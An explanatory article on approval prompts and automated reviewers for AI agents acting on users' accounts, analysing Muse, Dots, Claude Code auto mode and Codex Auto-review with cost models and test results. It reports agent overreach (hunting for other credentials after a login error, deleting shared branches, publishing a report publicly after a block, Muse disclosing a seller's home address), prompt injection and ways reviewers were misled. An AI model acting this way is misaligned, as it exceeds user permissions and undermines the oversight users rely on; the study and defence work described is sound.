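# Auto-approval and human confirmation in AI agents that act on users' accounts

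## What approval gates are and why agents have them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions through tools, such as sending an email or placing an order. Many agents now work through connected accounts, which are the user's own email, shopping or advertising accounts that the user has given the agent access to. An approval gate is any check that an action must pass before it runs. The checker can be a second AI model, a rule the user set in advance, or the user, who presses "allow" or "deny" on an on-screen message.

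By the end of 2026, approval gates were part of ordinary consumer software. According to Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026), OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can sign in to websites with a user's saved passwords, and a ChatGPT feature called Wallet completes purchases once the user approves them. Meta's agent Muse keeps comparing products after the shopper closes the app but needs separate approval for each purchase, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026).

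Developers choose how much an agent does between checks. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. This is separate from capability, so a very capable agent that has to consult the user before every step has little autonomy. The essay grades agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck or needs approval for something consequential. The essay lists "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of that role.

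### How an action reaches an account

The AI model inside an agent acts on a user's account only through other software. The model reads the user's request and a list of available tools, then writes a tool call, which requests one action and gives its details, such as the recipient and text of a message. The software runs the call using the access the user granted when connecting the account. It returns the result to the model, which writes the next call, and this repeats until the task ends. The approval gate checks a call after the model writes it and before the software runs it. If the call fails the check, it never reaches the account, and the model can try something else or ask the user.

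Connecting an account and approving an action are separate permissions. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, changing when ChatGPT must ask for approval does not disconnect the account or revoke ChatGPT's access to it.

For example, a user selling a desk lamp online might tell an agent to answer the buyer, agree on a price and pay for the postage.

| Step | The tool call | What a gate here could stop |
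|---|---|---|
| Read the buyer's message | Open the marketplace inbox | The agent reading unrelated private messages |
| Answer the buyer | Send a message | A promise the seller would not make, or a home address |
| Agree a price | Send a message | A sale for less than the seller would take |
| Pay for postage | Buy a label, with weight, address and amount | The wrong parcel size, the wrong address, an inflated price |

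An agent selling an item for a user makes the same tool call to answer a buyer's question as it does to agree a price, because both are messages. A gate that sorts actions by tool therefore cannot distinguish "yes, it is still available" from an offer the seller has to honour. A person or a program has to read the message to tell them apart.

In September 2026, Matt Robb, a seller in Toronto, had Meta's AI agent Muse handle a Facebook Marketplace listing. Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed a price and arranged a pickup without Robb realising that anyone was coming, according to *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026), which drew on screenshots that Robb posted. Muse also gave the buyer Robb's home address, the focus of *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026). Robb was out, and the buyer waited about 20 minutes and left with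 nothing. Robb says that a standing message setting let Muse do all this, and that he had expected another approval before a visit, according to *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026). When Sood wrote, Meta was still investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used one it already had. An approval gate on purchases would not have helped, because Robb was selling.

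### Why an action goes wrong

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the AI company's coding agent, gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

The agent may be overeager, meaning that it understands the goal and is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and, instead of asking, began searching configuration files for other credentials that might work. In the lamp sale, an overeager agent might take ten dollars off because the buyer seemed hesitant. Any action beyond what the user asked for is generally called overreach, even if the agent took it to help.

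An agent can also make an honest mistake about what its action will affect. Anthropic's example is an agent that assumes a shared resource exists only for testing. If the inbox has two buyers called Sam, the agent could send the postage label to the wrong one.

A third cause is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file to divert the agent from its user's task. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes an agent that checks the user's calendar and recent emails to plan a group dinner, then encounters a malicious comment while looking for a restaurant. An agent that sells things is exposed to this because it has to read messages from strangers.

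Last, the model may be misaligned, which here means pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in the post that it did not currently see this in practice, though it evaluates every model it releases for misalignment.

A gate can stop the action in all four cases, even if nobody knows the cause. Some causes are harder for a checker to notice than others. Anthropic names three past incidents from its log: deleted code branches on a remote server, an engineer's access token uploaded to an internal cluster, and attempted changes to a live database. All three were overeager help, and the company calls such actions tricky to catch because they look like reasonable problem-solving. The log covers one company's programming work, so it doesn't show how common each cause is for an agent that handles shopping or email.

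### Which actions deserve a check

Users don't want to approve every page an agent opens, so approval gates apply only to some actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they do if they are wrong. In its design, fixed rules first block dangerous actions, other rules let low-risk ones through, and a person decides on the rest. OpenAI similarly calls for a closer look at actions that reach into another service, could reveal sensitive information or are hard to reverse, such as sending a message, changing who can see a file or making a purchase.

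This gives four properties: reversibility, money, the effect on other people, and private data. An action can carry a high risk on one and a low risk on another. In the lamp errand, the postage label costs a few dollars, which the carrier may refund, while the message with the home address is free to send but can't be taken back. A gate that checks only money would stop the label purchase and let the message through.

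Companies also differ on which actions need approval and which are banned. Muse asks before each purchase. Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, may not make purchases, create accounts, or permanently delete files or messages, whatever the user has allowed, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. The French company Mistral has its agent ask before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system, according to Mistral AI's *Safety and approvals*. So Muse would ask the lamp seller before buying postage, while Claude in Chrome would refuse to buy it.

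### From asking every time to no check at all

At the strict end, an approval prompt appears before each action. Claude in Chrome has a setting of this kind called "Manually approve".

Most products let the user loosen the approval requirement from the prompt itself. On ChatGPT's approval card, "Allow once" covers only the action on the screen, while "Always allow" creates a standing permission that also covers later actions. OpenAI does not offer "Always allow" for actions that require additional safety review. It also offers an intermediate setting, "Allow low-risk actions", under which a riskier action may still require approval or be refused.

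Standing permissions can be set for individual tools or actions. Anthropic lets an organisation's administrators mark each tool of a connected service as "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", so that Claude can, for example, search email but not send it. xAI's *Use Grok Bot* advises writing one short, narrow rule for each action, such as "Ask first before sending any external email", and avoiding broad rules such as "allow everything in the browser", because websites and tools change.

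With less human confirmation, an automated reviewer, a separate AI model, allows or blocks actions in the user's place. This is now a common default. New Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's main individual and team plans began using it by default on 14 August 2026, and an update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the same change for most Claude apps from late October. "Skip all approvals" in Claude in Chrome goes furthest, removing both the prompts and the automatic check. Outright bans still apply, and the agent still needs explicit permission before entering potentially sensitive information into a website.

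People use "auto-approve" for any setting that lets an agent act without asking the user. The term therefore covers very different setups, including agents with a second model checking their calls and agents with no checks at all. A mode with fewer prompts can also be stricter. Anthropic describes Claude Code's modes as different trade-offs between convenience and oversight, but the "don't ask" mode, which never interrupts the user, is among the strictest. It refuses any action that would otherwise trigger a prompt, unless the user has approved that kind of action in advance.

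### When a prompt is worth its cost

A prompt costs the user some time and attention, and it pays only if it prevents enough harm. In symbols, asking is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, d the chance that the user notices and refuses it, L the loss that a refusal avoids, and c the cost of the interruption.

The figures in this example are invented. An agent wants to make a $200 purchase that has a 2% chance of being wrong. If asked to approve a wrong purchase, the user would catch the mistake 60% of the time, and refusing would save the full $200. Asking therefore saves 0.02 × 0.6 × $200, or $2.40, on average. If the user takes 20 seconds to answer and values an hour at $30, asking costs about $0.17, so the agent should ask. For a $5 purchase with the same chances, asking saves only $0.06 on average, so the agent should go ahead without asking.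 With these figures, asking is worthwhile for purchases above about $14.

The probability d that a user catches a mistake depends partly on what the approval prompt shows. GeekRadar points out that when a user shops with Muse, the correct price for the wrong shoe size still looks plausible. A user who sees only the amount will approve the purchase.

The catch rate also depends on how many other prompts the user has answered. Attention declines as people answer many prompts, which is called approval fatigue. In a test of programming commands that Anthropic commissioned, people refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anyone deciding whether to add a prompt therefore has to count its effect on the others, which the formula leaves out. Suppose the agent also asks about forty $5 purchases, and the user's catch rate drops from 0.6 to 0.3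 as a result. The prompt for the $200 purchase now saves $1.20 instead of $2.40. Each small prompt saves $0.03, so the forty together save $1.20. The total is $2.40, the same as the single prompt saved before, but the forty extra prompts take about $6.70 of the user's time.

The formula leaves some things out. A user may refuse an action that was fine. An agent that works while the app is closed may wait hours for an answer rather than 20 seconds. The loss may also fall on someone other than the person who answers the prompt, as in Toronto, where the buyer stood outside for 20 minutes. The same formula works for an automated reviewer if d is the reviewer's catch rate and c is the computing cost plus the trouble caused by stopping harmless actions.

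Four views on how to approve an agent's actions differ over which of these quantities to change. The first is that the user should decide, but only be asked before consequential actions, where L is large and prompts are few enough to get attention. The second is that an automated reviewer should do the checking, since it can look at every action without tiring. The third is that the user or an employer should set the rules in advance, when there is time to think, and software should enforce them without a fresh judgement each time. The fourth is that the user should supervise the task as a whole rather than single actions, through a plan at the start, a view of the work in progress with a way to stop it, and a record of what the agent did.

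## The case for asking the user before consequential actions

An agent can spend its user's money on the wrong printer or send a rude email under the user's name. The recipient of that email will blame the user, no matter who wrote the software. People who favor asking first argue that whoever has to live with an action should have the chance to refuse it, at least when the action is costly or hard to undo.

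The user also knows things that no other checker can look up. Suppose someone asks an agent for bin bags and it finds two sizes at similar prices. Both match the request, so a second AI model checking the order against the request would approve either one. Only the user knows how big the bin is. People rarely think to mention such details in advance, and they discover some preferences only when they see the options.

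The argument is strongest for actions that nobody can reverse. An agent can easily redo a search or a draft, but it can't take back a message once someone has read it. A prompt just before sending gives the user a last chance to prevent the harm. In the lamp sale, a prompt would let the seller stop the message before a stranger got the home address, while with only a record of the agent's work, the seller would find out afterwards.

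A confirmation prompt also helps when someone has hijacked the agent. Meta lists leaks of private data and "forcing actions to be taken on a user's behalf" among the harms of prompt injection. An agent that is following an attacker's instructions can't be relied on to block harmful actions. If the user has to approve a payment, the attacker must deceive the user as well.

Asking the user protects against a hijacked model only if software outside the model forces the prompt, because the model could otherwise skip it. The prompt also has to show the tool call itself, with the real recipient and amount. If it shows only the model's description, a hijacked model could describe a payment to the attacker as a hotel deposit.

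### Confirmations in Operator and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI's Operator was a 2025 agent that used websites through a browser. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* how it asked for confirmation before finalising high-stakes actions such as placing an order or sending an email. In their tests, it also stopped before creating an account or sharing the user's location. Users could watch it work, take over and then let it resume.

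Operator was instructed to ask the user before any action covered by its policy on sensitive actions. Whether the user was asked therefore seems to have depended at least partly on the same model an attacker would try to hijack. ChatGPT agent, which replaced Operator later in 2025, also asked before purchases and other consequential actions.

### What Dots ask about

OpenAI's current agents, Dots, do much of their work without asking. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less. It checks the shop's price-match policy, then asks the user for approval only once, before starting a refund request in their name.

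Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a security site's guide to OpenAI's help pages, describes the main cases in which dots involve the user. OpenAI designed dots to ask before making a payment or a booking. For the most sensitive actions, such as changing a password or transferring money, the user has to take over and do the step by hand. A dot also needs approval to sign in to a website with a saved login. If the login comes from the password manager 1Password, the user checks the site's address and approves the login there, and the AI model doesn't receive the password.

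Once the user approves a sign-in, the dot stays signed in until the session expires, so it doesn't need approval again at each visit. Anything it does on the site afterwards has to trigger its own check.

A separate setting controls which websites a dot may open. Under "Always ask", the dot asks before it opens each new site, and OpenAI recommends against "Always allow". Asking before each new site can conflict with the aim of reserving prompts for actions that matter. For example, OpenAI suggests using a dot to watch for flats across several websites, and under "Always ask" the dot could prompt the user for every site before doing anything consequential.

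Payments get a stricter prompt. In *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, Steele (2026) reports that the user reviews the basket and its total, picks a card, and confirms with a fingerprint or Face ID. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), every purchase requires a security check, and the agent pays with a substitute token so that it never sees the actual card details. A hijacked agent can't supply the user's fingerprint, but it could still fill the basket with the wrong things, which the user would have to notice before confirming.

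Between confirmation prompts, the user can open an Activity view that lists the steps a dot has taken. The user also chooses what the dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. These prompts are one of several safeguards. In *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), OpenAI promises to "keep important decisions in your hands" and lists custom rules and a separate check before dots act.

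OpenAI expects agents to ask users for confirmation less often in the future. Steele reports that the company eventually wants agents to have more control over purchases, with users delegating more over time. Someone who defends confirmation because the money belongs to the user would want to know what will replace the fingerprint when that happens.

### Muse and the Sentinel program

Nothing Meta's agent Muse does reaches the internet unless a second agent, Sentinel, approves it. Meta's *Introducing Muse* describes Sentinel as running on the same cloud computer as Muse but separated from it at the system level.

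According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, Muse proposes an action, and Sentinel then allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. For example, if the user has let Muse read their inbox, Sentinel can allow it to open a plumber's last message without a prompt. Meta treats actions such as sending a reply or making a purchase as sensitive, so the user should get a prompt before Muse replies to the plumber. If the user has given Muse access only to read mail, Sentinel should block the reply.

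Users can limit these permissions to one task, service or transaction, or to a set period. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* reports that Sentinel separates permission to read from permission to write, and asks the user before doing anything consequential. Muse also keeps a full record of what it has done and what it plans to do.

Muse has no access to the user's payment details. When it pays through Link, Stripe's payment service, Link generates a single-use card number. An attacker who took control of Muse would have no reusable card number to steal, but a bad purchase that the user approved would still go through.

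Sentinel meets the first condition for protection against hijacking because Muse doesn't control whether the user is asked. A program therefore also chooses which actions the user sees. If Sentinel treats a consequential action as routine, the user doesn't learn that there was a decision to make. Sataua reported that the Toronto seller didn't know Muse had agreed to a pickup until the buyer turned up.

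Meta executives told Axios that asking people to approve every small action can lead them to approve requests reflexively, which can undermine safety. Muse therefore requests approval for more sensitive actions and carries out lower-risk tasks the user has already authorised. This is a reasonable design, but Meta also has a commercial interest in an agent that interrupts people less. Neither Meta's announcement nor the Axios report gives figures for how often Sentinel refers an action to the user or how often users refuse.

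### A test of people supervising an agent

Tang and colleagues tested supervision on ordinary web tasks, such as buying a product, subscribing to a video creator or posting a comment. They built 16 websites that imitated popular shops, social networks and video services. Each site contained one dark pattern, a design that manipulates people into doing something they didn't intend. For example, one site had a box already ticked to share the user's information, and another slipped an extra item into the shopping basket.

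In the first phase, six agents did the tasks alone. Four were general-purpose models connected to a browser (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash), and two were commercial products made for this kind of work (Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent). All four general-purpose models left the data-sharing box ticked. Claude and DeepSeek mentioned the box in their written reasoning but left it because it wasn't part of the task. Claude also noticed the extra item in the basket but went on to the checkout.

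Both commercial agents stopped at the ticked box and asked the user. Across all 16 sites, Operator avoided the trick on 11 and asked the user on the other five. The models without built-in confirmations went ahead and shared the data, which is some support for building them in. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may handle the same websites differently.

In the second phase, 22 participants, with an average age of about 31, took part in video sessions of roughly an hour. Each person did eight tasks alone and eight while supervising Operator, and the researchers varied the order. They didn't tell participants that the study was about dark patterns. They showed recordings of Operator so that everyone saw the same agent behaviour. Participants could pause the recording, approve by letting it continue, or disagree by skipping the task. They completed questionnaires and interviews after each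 task.

The paper reports that participants were less likely to fall for the trick in 14 of the 16 tasks when they supervised the agent. In its results table, however, supervisors did better on only ten tasks. They did worse on two, and on the other four nobody fell for the trick in either condition. Averaged over all 16 tasks, people avoided the trick 72% of the time when working alone and 85% of the time when supervising the agent.

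The tasks below include all five on which Operator had stopped to ask.

| Trick | People alone avoided it | Supervisors avoided it | Operator by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra item in the basket | 70% | 100% | Avoided it |
| Consent box already ticked | 33% | 80% | Stopped to ask |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% | Stopped to ask |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25% | 50% | Stopped to ask |
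| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% | Stopped to ask |
| Registration made to look compulsory | 40% | 25% | Stopped to ask |
| Misleading claims about what others do | 100% | 91% | Avoided it |

Each percentage is based on about 11 people, so one or two of them could account for the fall from 40% to 25% on the registration task. The comparison also mixes the effect of human supervision with the effect of Operator itself, which had fallen for none of the tricks when it worked alone. Operator probably deserves most of the credit for the result on the extra item in the basket.

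The five tasks on which Operator had stopped to ask are more informative about the human's contribution. On those tasks, supervisors avoided the trick in 54% of cases on average, compared with 33% for people working alone. That is a real improvement if it holds up in a larger study, but supervisors still let the trick through nearly half the time.

Some of the gain came from caution. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and so avoided tricks they hadn't identified. A user at home who wanted the product might be less willing to give up.

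### What supervision cost, and what people wanted to decide

Participants tended to look only where the agent was looking. They said they hadn't noticed a manipulative design 66% of the time when supervising the agent and 59% of the time when working alone. Part of that gap may be harmless, since there is less to notice when the agent avoids a trick, but the interviews suggest that some of it wasn't. One participant said of the products the agent had passed over, "I did not even see other ones." Another accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags, but after going back to the website thought the bags might be too small and said they wouldn't have chosen them.

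The screen made the agent harder to follow by showing its written plan in one panel and its live actions in another. Eight participants described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the page changed so quickly. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice. One assumed it had picked the cheapest product and asked the researcher whether that was right.

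Participants were happy to let the agent fill in forms and search settings menus, but they wanted to make decisions with real consequences themselves, particularly about spending that would be hard to reverse. They also wanted the agent to ask when several options were reasonable. Operator frustrated them because it asked before placing an order, but only after it had chosen the product. One participant wanted to see the top three choices before confirming anything.

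Any design that prompts the user only at checkout can make an agent's poor choices hard to catch. ChatGPT Wallet shows the items and the total, which is enough to catch a wrong quantity or an inflated price. To judge whether the agent chose well, the user also needs to see the other options.

Tang and colleagues therefore want agents to ask the user when instructions are vague or preferences matter, as well as before placing orders or sending emails. They also want each confirmation to show what the agent inspected, which options it considered and whether it noticed anything manipulative on the page. They write that confirmations without this evidence become "blind approvals".

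Asking users about choices interrupts them more often, and the paper warns that repeated confirmations would be a heavy burden. An agent could limit the interruptions by combining the choice with the confirmation. For example, it could show three kinds of bin bag with their sizes and total prices, and treat the user's pick as approval to buy. The user would then answer one question instead of two, and would have to think about it.

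### Prompts that nobody reads

The main objection is that a confirmation prompt doesn't protect users who approve it without reading it. It can even leave them worse off, because the company can point to their click as apparent consent when they complain. Tang and colleagues warn that without clear liability rules, responsibility falls by default on end users, who are least able to manage the risk.

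Frequent prompts can also push people to turn off the checks, so a strict policy can lead to less checking than a lenient one. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes this at OpenAI, whose coding agent Codex had to wait for approval before many mundane network requests and simple scripts. Frustrated users switched to Full Access, a mode in which the software around the agent enforces no rules. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times.

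OpenAI published this account while introducing an automated alternative to confirmation prompts, so it had reason to stress their drawbacks. Coding is also an unusually bad case for these prompts because a coding agent may run hundreds of small commands in an afternoon, while a person who asks an agent to book a hotel needs to approve only one booking.

Defenders of confirmation can accept nearly all of this and still argue that products should show fewer, clearer prompts and keep them for actions that matter. Tang and colleagues offer some support. Their participants mostly accepted what the agent did without much thought, but when it explicitly asked for confirmation, for example before placing an order, they almost always examined the action before approving it. However, they were on a video call with a researcher, which may have made them more careful than they would be in everyday use.

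Clearer wording makes a confirmation prompt easier to check. The lamp seller can't check much if the prompt shows only that the agent wants permission to send Sam a message. With the agreed price, the pickup time and the home address from the message on screen, the seller can spot the problem in a few seconds. The prompt's text should come from the tool call, for the reason given earlier, and should show the unusual part prominently.

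Prompting users only for important actions is harder, because something has to identify those actions reliably. Fixed triggers work well for payments. Wallet's security check applies to every purchase, so no program has to judge which purchases are important, but a user who buys many cheap things must complete it every time. Messages are harder to sort, and if a program mistakes a binding offer for a harmless reply, the user never sees a prompt.

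## The case for an automated reviewer

People who favour an automated reviewer compare it with users' actual handling of permission prompts, which is often careless. According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these prompts. Attentive users would also approve most of them, since most commands are safe. But Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a change to it.

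According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, people may keep approving an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than because they trust it more. If so, a company can't infer from repeated approvals that a user wants software to decide.

Many users go further and turn the prompts off. By June 2026, about half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without asking. Some of these rules allow every shell command, and many more allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips all permission checks. Trębacz and colleagues found similar habits inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with "python".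 One settings file let Codex launch another copy of itself with its protections off.

Unchecked actions contribute to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports, and actions that ran under auto-approve played a part in 80 of them. In 31 reports, users had approved a prompt that showed a command but not what it would do to their files. People file reports when something goes wrong, so these counts can't show how often auto-approve causes trouble.

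For a user who has turned off all confirmation prompts, an automated reviewer that catches most harmful actions is a clear improvement. It also checks the three-hundredth action as closely as the first.

For some work, an automated reviewer is the only realistic option. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., when nobody was awake to answer a prompt. The article also reports that, across all Claude Code use, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

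Trębacz and colleagues give another reason for using a second model. Training pushes the main agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval gate as an obstacle. A separate reviewer only has to decide whether a given action should run, and a company can test and improve it on that job alone.

### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated reviewer replaces most approval prompts. Each action goes through a series of checks in a fixed order, and the first check that applies determines the outcome.

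Claude Code first checks whether the user has set a rule to allow, deny or ask about an action, and generally follows any such rule. But auto mode suspends very broad "allow" rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the reviewer. Narrow rules, such as permission to run one particular test, still apply.

Next, Claude Code automatically allows actions that can do little harm. A fixed allowlist covers tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. Claude Code also allows edits to files in the project folder, except for some protected files. Anthropic reasons that developers can review these edits afterwards through version control, which keeps earlier versions of their files.

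Exempting file edits from review saves time but lets through some actions that should be stopped. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with deliberately ambiguous requests and examined 253 actions that changed something. The system as a whole missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped, largely because Claude made the changes through file edits that never reached the reviewer. A reviewer's own catch rate is therefore a poor guide to how the system handles actions that bypass it. The test used hard cases, so the miss rate in ordinary use should be much lower.

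Almost everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to connected services, goes to the reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier. In the first stage, the reviewer answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, a second stage receives the same material, reasons through it and makes the final decision. Otherwise the action runs. Most actions pass the first stage and so avoid the slower second one.

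The March version had more than twenty default rules for blocking actions that destroy data or send it outside, weaken security, trust unknown sources, or bypass safeguards on shared systems. The reviewer also decides whether the user authorised the action, and it treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code, and the agent prepares to delete a batch of them from the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion is permanent, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

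### What the reviewer can read

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and the tool results. It removes the explanations because an agent that has done more than the user allowed might write that the user "implicitly approved this earlier", and the reviewer could accept that claim. It removes the tool results because they can contain prompt injections.

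Leaving this material out makes some actions harder to judge. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a computing job without saying which one, and the agent tries to cancel job 412. The reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked that number up or made it up.

Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs. The reviewer did worse on cases of overreach when it was also given the agent's messages and the tool results. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. The current reviewer also reads a file of standing instructions for the project. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks whether there is any and passes the result to the reviewer.

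The agent still reads web pages and files, so an attacker can try to divert it. A separate scanner checks tool results first and adds a warning when something resembles prompt injection. To succeed, an attack has to get past the scanner, divert the agent, and produce an action that the reviewer approves.

### After a block

The task normally continues after a block. Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to proceed, or asks the user. In one case at Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next.

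After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the approval prompts return. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the next action. Users can't change these thresholds. They can open a list of recent blocks and approve one of the actions for another try. Automated runs usually have no user to ask. The March version ended such a run when it reached a threshold, while the current one refuses the action and lets Claude keep working.

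### What the second stage gives up

In March 2026 Anthropic published results for the first stage alone and for the two stages together.

| Test set | Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

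The second stage reviews only actions the first has flagged, so it can release those actions but can't block any that the first stage allowed. Some of the actions it releases are harmful, which is why misses rise as false blocks fall.

Adding the second stage makes sense when harmless actions greatly outnumber harmful ones. If ten of 10,000 actions were harmful, the first stage alone would, at Anthropic's rates, stop about nine of them, along with about 850 harmless actions. With both stages, the reviewer would stop about eight harmful actions and only 40 harmless ones. Users would probably go back to the mode with no checks if the reviewer stopped 850 harmless actions.

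The 17% figure is rough because it comes from only 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. The sample also omits overreach that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

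Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" and says that how to judge it depends on what the user would otherwise do. The automated reviewer is a substantial improvement for someone who had skipped every check, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads each prompt.

### Codex Auto-review

Codex relies on its reviewer for fewer decisions because it works inside a sandbox, a closed area of the computer. There it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands, but it has no network access by default. To go beyond those limits, it files a request, and a second Codex agent called Auto-review answers in the user's place. The reviewer also handles some calls to connected apps and visits to new websites. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

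Auto-review approved 713 of the 720 actions in OpenAI's snapshot that would have interrupted people under manual approval, and refused the other seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

Auto-review receives more information than Anthropic's reviewer does. It gets the agent's tool results and visible updates, though not its hidden reasoning, and can look things up without changing anything. It could therefore check where job 412 came from, but the same access exposes it to text that an attacker may have written.

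Auto-review caught 90.3% of synthetic overreach cases in OpenAI's tests. Anthropic's figures imply that its reviewer caught 83% of real cases, and it caught about 94% of Anthropic's synthetic attempts to send data outside. These results can't establish which reviewer is better, because the two companies tested on different cases.

Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had also approved, which OpenAI presents as a sign that it rarely gets in the way. But Trębacz and colleagues also argue that users approve commands without fully understanding them. If so, Auto-review's agreement with them is weak evidence that its approvals were right.

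OpenAI warns that Auto-review does not guarantee security. Its testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands. The reviewer also never examines actions that stay inside the sandbox, so it would not catch Codex deleting the wrong file in a folder it is allowed to edit. Like auto mode, Auto-review stops the agent after repeated refusals, either three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

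### Evidence from real sessions

The most favourable production figures for auto mode come from May and June 2026. Anthropic took sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, and had a model grade each one for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severity ran from 0 to 10, with 7 meaning damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

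At severity 7 or above, 6.3% of flagged manual sessions contained a harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged auto-mode sessions. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, and the announcement doesn't give the share of all sessions that the safety system flagged in each mode. If it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, serious unintended harm would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions, which would reverse the result.

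Users also chose which mode to work in. Vorwerck describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. If many users do this, manual sessions involve more dangerous work and would show more serious harm even if both kinds of check worked equally well. The figures are consistent with Anthropic's claim that auto mode prevents harm, but the difference could also come from which tasks users chose to do in each mode.

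Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included at least one block. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the reviewer is useful, but false blocks alone could produce a similar number. At a false block rate of 0.4%, a session with 25 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of containing at least one false block. Someone would have to examine the blocked actions to find out how many should have been blocked.

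### Tests with planted attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. It shared successful attacks with Anthropic. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it protects. Apollo tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to.

The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across shared and unseen attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The result on unseen attacks is better evidence of real improvement, because Anthropic couldn't tune the reviewer to them. Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% isn't an estimate of what the reviewer misses in normal use.

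Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with Codex on 72 prompt injection scenarios. Trajectory ran each scenario ten times, and the attacks succeeded at these rates:

| Agent | No reviewer | With automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with recent Claude models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The result of zero successful attacks is mostly due to Claude itself. Claude resisted nearly every attack without a reviewer, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. In Codex, by contrast, Auto-review cut successful attacks by more than two thirds. The test is good evidence that these Claude models resisted these attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but much weaker evidence about which company has the better reviewer.

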